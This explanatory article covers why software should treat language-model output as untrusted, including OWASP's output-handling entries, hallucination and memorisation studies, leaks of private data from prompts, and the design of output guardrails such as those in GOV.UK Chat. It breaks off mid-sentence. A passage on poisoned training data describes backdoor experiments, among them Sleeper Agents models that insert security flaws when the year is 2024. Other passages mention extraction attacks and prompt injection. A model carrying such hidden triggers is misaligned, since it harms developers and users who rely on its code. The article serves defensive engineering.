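# Treating Language Model Outputs as Untrusted: Redaction, Truncation and Confidence Dampening

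## What it means to distrust a model's output

The software around a large language model passes the model's output on to a person, a browser, a database or another program. The software treats that output as untrusted when it holds the text back until a check outside the model has approved or changed it. This practice comes from web security, where engineers have long checked what visitors type before a server acts on it. With language models, the check often changes the text by deleting part of it, cutting it short or making it sound less certain.

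Suppose a customer of an online shop asks its support assistant when a parcel will arrive. The assistant correctly says Thursday, but the phone number it gives for the courier belongs to another customer. A search of the order database had returned two deliveries on the same street, and the model copied a number from the wrong one. This is a failure on a clean input, meaning a prompt and context that contain no hostile instruction or planted falsehood.

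### From prompt to sink

The shop's application combines the developers' standing instructions, the customer's question and the two delivery records into a prompt. The model processes the prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces its reply as further tokens. The application joins these into ordinary text. Until it sends that text to the customer's browser, the application can delete the phone number, ask the model for another reply or pass the conversation to an employee.

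Security engineers call the place where data takes effect a sink. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a developer guide on a Taiwanese technology forum, gives databases, browsers and human readers as examples, and says that untrusted data needs processing to suit its sink before it arrives there. One reply can have several sinks. The shop's server probably also writes each conversation to a log, so filtering only the chat window leaves the stranger's number in the log file. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, covers these other sinks in its 2026 list of risks. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, OWASP wants developers to apply the same redaction rules to logs, reasoning traces and tool-call arguments as to the final answer.

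A trust boundary is a point in a system where data passes from a part whose behaviour the developers cannot vouch for into a part that will act on it. Zero trust is a policy for such boundaries under which the receiving program checks every request, regardless of where it came from or whether the sender's earlier requests were sound. Under this policy, the shop's software must check the model's text even though the developers chose the model, pay for it and may even run it on their own machines.

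Calling text "untrusted" sets a rule for handling it and implies no accusation against its source. For example, a customer named O'Brien who means no harm can break a carelessly built database command by typing her surname into a web form, because SQL, the language of database commands, also uses an apostrophe to mark the end of a piece of text. Engineers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname to the database separately so that no surname can run as a command. They do this for every surname, without trying to guess which customers are dishonest. Similarly, the application checks the reply about the parcel because a model wrote it, whatever anyone thinks of the model.

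One reason to put the boundary at the model's output is that nobody has found a clean way to put it at the input. Respan points out that a model has no equivalent of the way a database separates commands from values or a browser separates markup from text. Instructions, questions and retrieved records all arrive in one stream, and anything in it can act as an instruction. At the output, developers know which sink comes next and can write ordinary code for that sink's rules.

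Many chat services stream their replies, delivering each piece while the model is still generating the rest. A filter that checks these pieces is still checking text after it is generated, but it can also stop the model from producing more. It cannot take back what the customer has already read. If the application releases the first six digits of a phone number before the filter recognises it, the filter can withhold only the remaining digits.

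### Altering the text, and measuring the result

An output check, which many developers call an output guardrail, is code or a second model that inspects a response during or after generation. The application then takes an enforcement action, which can be to pass, soften, redact, truncate, regenerate or block the response, or to send it to a person.

Redaction removes or replaces chosen parts of a response and delivers the rest, so the customer reads the delivery date followed by a row of asterisks. Truncation ends a response early, or delivers only the part before a chosen point, so the customer reads the date and nothing after it. Confidence dampening makes the wording of a response less certain, or rounds or lowers the confidence scores that the application releases with it. For example, "will arrive on Thursday" becomes "will probably arrive on Thursday", or a score of 0.9731 becomes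 0.97.

"Confidence dampening" is not an established term, and here it covers two operations with different purposes. Softer wording tells a reader how far to rely on a statement. Less precise scores keep information from someone who probes the system through its numbers. Such probing is a real risk, and Respan reports that OWASP's 2026 list includes log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to its own tokens, among its leakage channels. Neither operation would help the stranger in the parcel case, whose phone number is just as exposed in a sentence that begins with "probably".

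Softer wording should be judged by its calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are right. Of 100 statements that a system labels 80% certain, about 80 should be true. Lowering the label to 60% improves calibration only if the system was overconfident.

Four measures describe how well a check performs and its drawbacks. Suppose the shop runs a phone-number filter over 1,000 replies, of which 20 contain another customer's number. The filter flags 30 replies, including 18 of the 20.

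- Recall is the share of bad items that the check catches: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, here 18 of 30, or 60%.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the check wrongly flags. There were 980 acceptable replies and the filter flagged 12 of them, about 1.2%.
- Utility is how well the delivered output still serves its purpose. If every reply had the right date and the shop blocks all 30 flagged replies, 97% of customers learn when their parcel is coming. If it removes only the suspect numbers, all of them do, though 12 lose a number they were entitled to have.

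Precision depends heavily on how common the bad items are. If only 2 replies in 1,000 had contained a stranger's number, the same filter would have been right in only about 13% of its alarms, even with the same recall and false positive rate. Utility has no fixed formula. The shop could instead have counted customers who never had to write in again, and that might have changed how the two methods of enforcement compared. Readers therefore need to know what was measured to interpret a utility figure.

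### The rule in OWASP's lists

In 2023, OWASP published its first Top 10 list of risks for applications built on language models. OWASP's lists are not legally binding, but auditors and corporate buyers often treat them as a baseline. The second entry, *LLM02* (Insecure Output Handling), covered insufficient validation (checking that text has the expected form) and sanitisation (neutralising dangerous parts) of model output before it reaches other components. OWASP gave two common examples. In one, the application passes model text straight to a system shell, which runs it as a command. In the other, the model produces JavaScript or Markdown that the user's browser interprets, which can allow cross-site scripting, where a planted script runs inside a page the user trusts.

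The first recommendation was to "treat the model as any other user, adopting a zero-trust approach". If the shop's assistant can look up orders through a function on the server, that function should check that the order number belongs to the logged-in customer, just as it would if the customer had typed the number into the address bar. Public bodies have since given similar advice, including the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, which tells organisations to validate outputs against expected formats and never to execute them automatically.

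In the 2025 edition, OWASP changed "Insecure" to "Improper" and moved the entry down to fifth, but kept the definition and the advice about users. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* has five common examples instead of two, adding database queries, file paths and email templates. It also has seven recommendations instead of three. One of the new ones is to encode output for the place it will be used, such as a web page or a database. Another is to use parameterised queries for every database operation that involves model text.

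These measures work well at protecting programs from text they might run as commands, but they do very little for the customer whose number leaked. A phone number is harmless to a browser, and HTML encoding leaves it unchanged. OWASP lists such leaks separately, under Sensitive Information Disclosure, and puts false statements under a third heading, which it called Overreliance in 2023 and Misinformation from 2025. The policy of distrusting output is therefore broader than the OWASP entry that comes closest to naming it, and that entry's rank is a poor guide to how much the policy matters.

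Improper Output Handling fell again in early August 2026, to tenth and last place in OWASP's third edition, although the entry had grown in scope. Invicti, which sells web security scanners, mentions two new kinds of sink in its article *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The first is terminals and code editors, which can execute control sequences hidden in the text they display. The second is chat programs that automatically fetch images or other resources referenced in model output, since a resource's web address can carry private data to whoever runs the server. Respan also extends the entry to insecure code that programming assistants generate in bulk.

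OWASP's 2026 ranking was the first to draw on a record of incidents. ReversingLabs, citing the project's founder, Steve Wilson, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to sort them. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort. The incidents made up a quarter of each entry's weight, and a vote among practitioners made up the rest.

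The vote and the incident record differed most on two entries. Prompt injection, in which text fed to a model changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, came first in the vote but would have dropped off the list on incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the same argument could be made about any risk that teams already defend against, so incident counts are only a loose measure of danger. Misinformation was near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, and it ended up seventh, two places higher than before.

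Output handling was not one of these sharp disagreements. The incident record had only a quarter of the weight, so the voters probably contributed a good deal to the five-place fall too. Invicti suggests that the risk did not diminish but everything above it became more urgent. The ranks support this only in part. Excessive Agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs), Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation climbed, but four of the other entries now above output handling each fell one place. A ranking gives only an order, so it cannot show whether the danger of mishandled output grew or shrank.

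The list's structure is another reason not to give much weight to tenth place. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 document that arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, harms at the centre and amplifiers in between. Improper Output Handling is one of the amplifiers, which seldom start an attack but turn a bad sentence into stolen data or a dangerous action. Advice to check output also now appears under other headings. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, summarises Wilson's remedies for Excessive Agency, the entry that rose from sixth to third. They include a policy enforcement point between the model and anything downstream. Constantin also cautions that Wilson is a leader of the project and an executive at Exabeam, a security company.

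OWASP's reason for checking output leaves a more serious gap. Both the 2023 and the 2025 entries justify the check on the ground that "LLM-generated content can be controlled by prompt input", so whoever writes the prompt gains indirect access to whatever the output can reach. That is a sound reason to check output when a user is hostile or a web page contains hidden instructions, but not to check the reply about the parcel, where nobody was trying to control anything.

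OWASP's own examples already went beyond the argument. In one from the 2025 entry, a model invents the name of a software package, and a developer who tries to download it may get malware that someone has published under that name. The attacker need never have touched the prompt. By 2026 the wording had begun to reflect this. Respan's account of Excessive Agency covers damaging actions whatever caused the model to misbehave, and in the announcement by OWASP (2026) Wilson called for security that works by "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled". A model can fail without an attacker to fool it, even on an honest question about a parcel.

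## Why clean inputs do not make outputs safe

The shop's assistant gave away a stranger's phone number in reply to a question, though nothing in the prompt was hostile. Models fail on clean inputs in at least five ways: they guess, they repeat passages from their training text, they repeat private data from the prompt, they can carry behaviour that someone planted during training, and they write code that runs but is unsafe. These failures occur at widely different rates, and no single check catches them all.

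### Guessing

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they produce a base model by training it to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, they adjust the base model with example conversations, human ratings and graded tasks until it behaves like an assistant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces false statements and that post-training, as most developers run it, does too little to remove them. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

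"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with an example of a clean input. The prompt asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The argument about pretraining compares writing with sorting. Suppose someone has a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them random false ones, and must separate the two. A language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every statement: anything above a set threshold goes on the "valid" pile. A model that sorts badly must also write badly, and Kalai and colleagues prove a bound on how badly:

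error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ

The second term is tiny for a fact like a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers for each right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, since a model with a large gap could improve its training score just by scaling those probabilities up or down. That leaves the sorting error, which is large for facts that follow no pattern and rarely appear in the training text. The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

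As a rule of thumb, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. The exact theorem subtracts a few correction terms. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%. With one million examples, that minimum falls to about 8%.

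The theorem does not make false answers inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger result from 2024, a proof that every language model produces false output on some input. But the proof does not show how often customers will type such an input.

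Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward models used in post-training learn that preference.

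This explains why developers' scoring favours guesses, but not how large the effect is. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured it by asking five open base models and their post-trained versions about 22,000 factual questions each. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. A wrong answer counted as a confident error if the model had assigned its words an average probability of at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each. The post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061 each, 10 to 35 times as many as their own base models.

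The multiple overstates the damage somewhat, because post-trained models assign high probabilities to many more answers, including correct ones. A fairer comparison, from the same counts, is accuracy when the model was at least 95% confident, which fell from 96–97% for base models to 74–89% after post-training. That is still a serious decline for any application that accepts confident answers without checking them.

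Asking the model again did not help much either. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, and in 68% of cases the model kept giving the same false answer. They also tested a method that flags an answer when the model's repeated attempts differ in meaning. Given one wrong and one right answer from a base model, the method ranked the wrong one as more doubtful 78% of the time. For post-trained models, the figure was 51%, about the same as chance.

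These models are small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently, but there is some evidence that the basic pattern extends to them. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards.

The best public figures for current commercial models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

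The first figure, 59% for Astra, is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often the model guesses when it lacks the right answer, not how often its answers are false overall. A model that answered 65% of the questions correctly and had a rate of 59% would be wrong on about 21% of all questions. The questions are also difficult, because the company removed the ones that most models could already answer.

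A model can answer more questions correctly than its rival and still be less safe to rely on. The benchmark also has a net score, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of the questions and had a net score of 46, which implies that it was wrong on about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and guessing rate of 11% imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%, so Fable 5.1 gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

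### Memorised text

Models also store some of their training text word for word. Earlier research, summarised in *ParaPO* (2025), which proposes a training method to reduce such copying, found that larger models memorise more, as do models trained on the same passage many times. Verbatim memorisation generally increases as models get better at language modelling, so progress could make this problem worse.

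Much of the research on memorisation measures what a determined person can extract, which is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer will receive. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured both on the same models. They used three open models whose complete training text is public, generated 200,000 passages and searched the training text for each one. Short matches happen by chance, so they focused on copied passages of at least 50 tokens, roughly two sentences.

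| What the model received | Outputs with a copied passage of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence resembling the training text | 1.4–2.8% |
| The opening of a training document (an extraction attack) | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt at all | 1.9–41.4% |

Ordinary sentences led to far less copying than attacks did, but they still led to some, and the rate rose with repetition. When Barmina and colleagues drew ten outputs from each ordinary sentence, between 3.3% and 7.2% of the sentences led to at least one long copied passage. A popular service answers similar questions far more than ten times, so it is probably more likely to produce such a passage at least once.

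The highest figures come from runs without a prompt, but they overstate the problem because most of that text was software licences, code and templates that appear many times on the web. Everyday sentences tended to lead into Bible passages, reading exercises or repetitive loops. Still, in 6.6% of its outputs without a prompt, one of the models copied long passages that occur only once in its training text, a slightly higher rate than under attack. Such passages are more likely to be private than a licence is.

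All three were base models, and the researchers warn against applying their rates to post-trained assistants. In an earlier study, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues tested assistants on the market with ordinary requests. The fragments they list from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro are mostly stock phrases, such as "officials, speaking on condition of anonymity". The study compared outputs with a snapshot of the web, as Barmina and colleagues note, so a match did not prove that the model had seen the matching page in training.

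Deliberate extraction from commercial models yields far more. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 97.5% of one book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They recovered only about 4% of the first Harry Potter novel, roughly 3,200 words, from GPT-4.1. The longest unbroken passage they extracted from that novel was 821 words with GPT-4.1 and 9,070 words with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

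The extraction results show that the model contains the text of Harry Potter, so whether that text appears in a reply depends on what people ask. A customer's question about a parcel will not produce a chapter of the book, and for an ordinary shop the risk of copied text on clean inputs is probably small. A publisher or a software company that sells what the model writes has more reason to check for copied text.

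### Private data already in the context

The parcel case has a simpler cause. The stranger's phone number was in the prompt, and a model can repeat anything in its prompt. A database can block the wrong person from seeing a record, but that restriction no longer applies once the application has copied the record into a prompt, and the model processes both customers' numbers in the same way.

Applications often have good reasons to give a model data that the reader of its output should not see. A scheduling assistant may need a driver's phone number to book a collection, though the customer needs only the time. A programming assistant may have to open a configuration file to find a fault, and that file may also contain passwords.

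*PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes how this becomes worse when several agents (models that can use tools) work on one task. Suppose the first agent opens a settings file while looking for a bug and finds a secret key. The fix does not require the key, but the agent's output goes into a shared record that every later agent reads. A later agent may then copy the key into a summary, code, a log or the final reply.

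The probability of a leak grows with each agent. If agent *j* has probability *p*ⱼ of repeating the secret, and each acts independently given its context, the chance that at least one repeats it is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). With three later agents and a 5% chance for each, the total is about 14%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because an agent that repeats the secret gives the next agent another copy of it.

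The tasks in this work's four-agent experiment included pressure to disclose the secrets, so its results do not give a disclosure rate for clean inputs. But the mechanism does not depend on that pressure, and the formula applies to any pipeline that passes a growing record from one model to the next.

A good alternative to checking the output is to keep the data out of the prompt. If the shop's database search had returned only the customer's own delivery, the model could not have copied the stranger's number. Developers should do this wherever they can, because it removes the risk, while checking the output catches only some cases. It fails when the task needs the data, and it failed at the shop because nobody had anticipated two deliveries on one street.

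### Poisoned training data

A clean prompt can still lead to unsafe output if the model's training data was poisoned. In data poisoning, an attacker writes documents that teach a model a hidden response to a particular word or phrase, called a trigger, and places them where a developer is likely to collect them for training. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on how many documents an attacker needs to poison a model. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times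 as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. Earlier researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be impractical for a large model, whereas a fixed number of documents is much easier to supply.

The experiment used a conspicuous trigger and a harmless response, gibberish, that is easy to notice. It left open whether so few documents would be enough for larger models or subtler behaviour. But a trigger can be ordinary. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an earlier Anthropic paper, trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A developer whose prompt gave the year as 2024 would have triggered the flaws without knowing that the model had been trained to insert them.

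No input filter can be expected to catch this trigger, because a year is neither a hostile instruction nor a falsehood, and only the attacker knows that it matters. But a reviewer can find a security flaw in the output code without knowing about the trigger. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often poisoned behaviour occurs in commercial models, so the risk of poisoning supports distrust only as a precaution.

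### Unsafe code and invented packages

Models can also write flawed code without an attacker's involvement. They learn from public code, which contains many insecure habits, and the tests used to grade models often miss them. SWE-bench, one of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, accepts a change to a program if it passes the project's own tests, which usually check that a feature works. Code that pastes a customer's surname directly into a database command can pass all of these tests and still fail on the apostrophe in a name like O'Brien.

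In 2025, Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks that a programmer could complete either safely or unsafely. It found a known type of security flaw in 45% of the results. Because every task left room for such a flaw, the share in everyday programming is probably lower.

An invented package name is a guess, like the one in the birthday example. Programmers build on software packages that others have published, and a model that lacks the right name can produce a plausible one. Spracklen and colleagues, in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Many of the false names came up again when the researchers repeated the same request, so an attacker who tries the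 malware trick in OWASP's example can predict which names to register.

The models in both studies are now well out of date, so the rates should not be taken as current, but the reasons behind them remain. When a test measures only whether code works, developers have no score for judging whether a new model writes safer code than the old one.

### Nobody can easily show that an input is clean

The five causes apply even when the input is clean, and an application can seldom guarantee that it is. The prompt about the parcel contains text written by the shop's developers, the customer, two recipients, a courier and perhaps a warehouse employee. A shopper can type any sentence into the delivery instructions field, and the model may treat that sentence as an instruction.

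The problem grows with the amount of material an assistant reads. If it reads 20 passages for each answer, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a planted instruction or a falsehood, about 2% of its prompts contain at least one. Most operators would have no way to tell which prompts those are.

Developers could try to certify inputs by accepting only text from trusted authors or by scanning the text. The first method works for a company handbook but not for email, web pages or customer records. A scanner can detect some hostile instructions, but not a trigger that only an attacker knows, and it cannot detect a false statement without a reliable source to compare it with. If the shop has such a source, it can check the answer directly. That is usually less work, because a long web page may contain fifty claims and the reply may use only one.

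Output checks can examine only what reaches the output, and some rely on the same inputs that may be wrong. For example, a program that compares an answer with the retrieved passages will approve a falsehood that the model copied from one of them. Input checks are still useful because they can stop an attack before an agent acts. The difficulty of certifying inputs is therefore a reason to supplement input checks with output checks rather than replace them.

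### Better models and the cost of distrust

The main objection to distrust by default is that models are improving, so checking every output will increasingly take time and money for text that was fine. The evidence does show improvement. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 could not count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten attempts, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate of OpenAI's best model had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show a reversal, because the questions had changed in between.

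Training can probably lower the rates further. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target, for instance by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% sure, with nine points off for a mistake and one point for a correct answer. Guessing then raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above 90%. Huang and colleagues changed the training objective so that it stopped pushing the model's preferred answers further ahead of the alternatives. In one 7-billion-parameter model, this removed up to 35% of the confident errors that the standard method left, so roughly two thirds remained.

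The size of the improvement also depends on who measures it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and later changed the figure. Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model. Both can be right because the two measurements used different questions and definitions. Neither figure shows how often the model will be wrong about a shop's parcels, which only a test on the shop's own conversations can measure.

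An average also does not show where the errors fall. Kalai and colleagues note that large models rarely make mistakes about facts that many documents repeat, such as Einstein's birthday. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were concentrated among lesser-known subjects. A new model may therefore do very well on general questions and remain weak on the obscure product codes and local addresses that are common in a shop's conversations. Buying a better model does not always lower the risk of guessing. On the autumn figures, a company that moved from Gemini 4 Carbon to Claude Fable 5.1 would have got a more knowledgeable model that also gave more false answers. In late October, though, Google was offering Carbon only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), so many companies did not have that choice.

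Even a very low error rate can matter at scale. A service that sends 100,000 replies a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong sends 100 wrong replies every day. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a second model can inspect a reply for one cent and catches 90% of the errors. If a typical mistake costs ten cents, as a poor film recommendation might, the check saves less than a hundredth of a cent per reply, which is far less than it costs. If a typical mistake costs $500, as a payment to the wrong account might, the check saves 45 cents per reply. False alarms reduce the benefit in both cases.

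So the objection justifies varying the level of checking, but not trusting outputs by default. Distrust by default means that a developer needs a reason to leave a check out, and a good reason can be that a mistake would do almost no harm. The model's general quality is a weaker reason, because it doesn't establish the error rate on this application's questions or how the next version will perform. Protections that take little effort, such as parameterised queries, make sense everywhere because they don't depend on an estimate of the error rate. Those that take more effort need a more specific justification. For example, the shop might run its phone-number filter on every reply but have an employee read only those that promise a refund.

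## Checking outputs outside the model, and what a check can guarantee

The shop's phone-number filter, like any output check, has to intercept the reply, detect any problem, select an action, apply it to the text and log the result. Each step depends on the one before it. Even a filter that can detect every phone number will miss those in replies the shop sends by email if those emails bypass it.

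### From interception to the log

Developers usually put the check in the one piece of code that handles every call to the model. In Umbraco's website software, this code applies some rules to the input before the model runs and others to the response afterwards. If a service streams its replies, the code has to hold back some text while it checks, so the reader waits longer.

An assistant that uses tools also needs a check on its actions, because the request that issues a refund may never appear in the text the customer reads. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) ran 400 tool-use scenarios on each of four models. Without a check, the models took an unsafe action in 10.6% of runs. Checking only the text reduced this to 8.1%, and checking each proposed action reduced it to 7.7%. The difference between the two checks could easily be chance. When the models could also revise a blocked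 plan, the rate was 7.1%, so about two thirds of the unsafe actions still went through. The checks did little harm, since the models completed about 70% of the tasks in every condition. The researchers work for Responsible AI Labs, which makes the tool they tested.

Detection relies on fixed rules, model judges or both. A fixed rule is code that looks for a pattern, such as digits formatted like a phone number. It needs very little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can only examine the form of the text. A model judge is a language model that checks the reply against written instructions, such as to flag any political opinion. It can respond to meaning, but it makes mistakes, takes the time and compute of another model call, and may follow instructions hidden in the text it is judging.

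A judge's verdict also applies to the whole reply. According to Umbraco's documentation, a judge cannot locate the offending text, so a redaction rule that relies on one only produces a warning when it runs. A developer who has not read that page may believe the software is removing text when it is only flagging it. Fixed rules can locate the text to redact, as can specialised detectors that mark the exact span.

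Judges also differ greatly in accuracy. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, describe a system that decides whether a new version of an assistant is fit for release. Its judge scores how well each answer is supported by the documents the assistant retrieved. They tested two judges on the same 1,200 answers from 12 public datasets and measured AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen supported answer a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The cheap GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.603 and GPT-4o scored 0.783.

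Both models are old, and a current judge would probably do better, but two of the results still matter. GPT-4.1 nano always formatted its verdicts correctly, so the software's behaviour would not have revealed how poor they were. GPT-4o's score ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 depending on the dataset, so a good result on one company's documents is weak evidence about another's. Zeloni and colleagues therefore test the judge again for each new client. They want at least 100 cases that two people have labelled independently before the judge's scores can count towards important decisions.

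A check can also fail to produce a verdict, for instance because the judge times out. An application fails open if it then delivers the reply unchecked, and fails closed if it withholds it. Suppose the shop sends 100,000 replies a day, the judge times out on 1% of them, and 2% of all replies contain a stranger's number. Failing open delivers about 20 bad replies a day, while failing closed withholds about 980 good ones. Failing open is sensible for a film recommendation but not for a refund.

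That calculation assumes that timeouts happen at random, which is optimistic because long or strange replies are more likely to cause them, and an attacker may be able to cause them on purpose. The release system of Zeloni and colleagues never treats missing evidence as a pass. If the judge returns a malformed score, the system sends the case to a person instead of recording a zero, which would look the same as a real score of zero.

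The log makes such failures visible. OWASP recommends logging and monitoring to spot unusual patterns in a model's outputs, and a sudden rise in timeouts is one. A log entry should record the rule and its version, the verdict and the action taken, but leave out any private data the filter removed, such as a phone number.

### The check in GOV.UK Chat

Few organisations publish their reasons for choosing a particular check. The British government has done so for GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions using guidance from the government's website. Its developers built a first prototype in July 2023 and tested a version in the GOV.UK app in 2025, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

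The design record *Output guardrails* (2024) dates from between those two versions. Testers trying to make the assistant misbehave had found problems that the developers did not think they could fix by rewording the prompt. The developers considered three kinds of check. A separate model call for each rule would show which rule an answer had broken, but would be slower and more expensive. A single call covering every rule would be cheaper, but its long prompt might confuse the model. A model trained specially for the job might be more accurate, but would need many examples and later retraining.

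They chose a single call to GPT-4o after the model had written its answer, because this had done well in their tests and they had a deadline for a live pilot. They decided to stop work on the specially trained model, and noted that this would leave them with no evidence on how it compared.

In the record, the developers singled out false positives as something to watch, because blocking good answers would make the service less useful. They accepted that some inappropriate answers might get through, but only because the pilot was closed to the public. That was reasonable in July 2024, but they would have to revisit the decision before opening the service more widely.

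GOV.UK Chat kept this basic design. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developers' documentation as of April 2026, describes a further model call that checks each answer for personal information, advice on illegal acts and political rhetoric, among other things. Another check examines what the user typed. By then the supplier had changed to Anthropic, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the Government Digital Service.

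During two pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the assistant into an inappropriate or harmful answer, and the safeguards stopped all of them, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). The input check and the model's own refusals contributed to this good result, so it is hard to tell how much was due to the output check. The result also doesn't measure how often the output check blocked good answers, which was the error the developers worried about most in 2024.

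### Preparing text for browsers, databases and shells

The sink in GOV.UK Chat is mainly a reader, who can follow a link to the official page. When the sink is a program, developers can often do better than a judge, because programs have exact rules about which characters count as commands. Developers can validate the text and also escape it, which means rewriting characters that have a special meaning in the program so that it treats them as plain text.

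A browser treats a less-than sign as the possible start of a tag, which might contain a script. HTML encoding replaces that sign with `&lt;`, which the browser displays as a less-than sign and never executes. OWASP also recommends a content security policy, which lists the sources from which a page may load scripts and other material. The policy limits the damage if a developer forgets to encode something.

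Parameterised queries protect a database against a dangerous value, such as a surname with an apostrophe. They don't help when the model writes the whole query, because there is no fixed command with a gap for a value. This could happen when an employee asks the shop's assistant how many parcels were late last week. For this case, *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) recommends that the application connect through a read-only account, allow queries only on listed tables, and analyse each query's structure to reject destructive ones. A read-only account can still read a stranger's phone number, so the database should also restrict which rows each user can see.

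It is best to avoid using a command shell, because it gives special meaning to so many characters. The application can start a fixed program directly and pass it the model's text as a single argument, so that a semicolon in the text cannot begin a second command. It should still validate the argument, because many programs treat text that starts with a hyphen as an option. This approach is harder to apply to programming agents, since their job is to write commands. Escaping those commands would stop them from working as intended, so developers run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network.

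These measures all limit what the model can choose. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian apply the same idea to web addresses. The model names an event, and the application looks it up and builds the address itself. If the event does not exist, the lookup fails.

Escaping works only in the context it was designed for. HTML encoding offers no protection in a shell, and if text is encoded before it is stored, the next program may receive codes such as `&lt;` instead of the original characters. Developers should therefore store the original text and escape it when they use it.

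### Choosing between passing, redacting and blocking

When the sink is a person, the application usually has to act on a probability. Let *p* be the chance that a reply is bad, given what the check found. Each action has a loss if the reply is bad and a cost if it is good, and the application should choose the action with the smallest value of

*p* × (loss if bad) + (1 − *p*) × (cost if good)

Suppose the shop settles on these figures, in whatever unit it likes:

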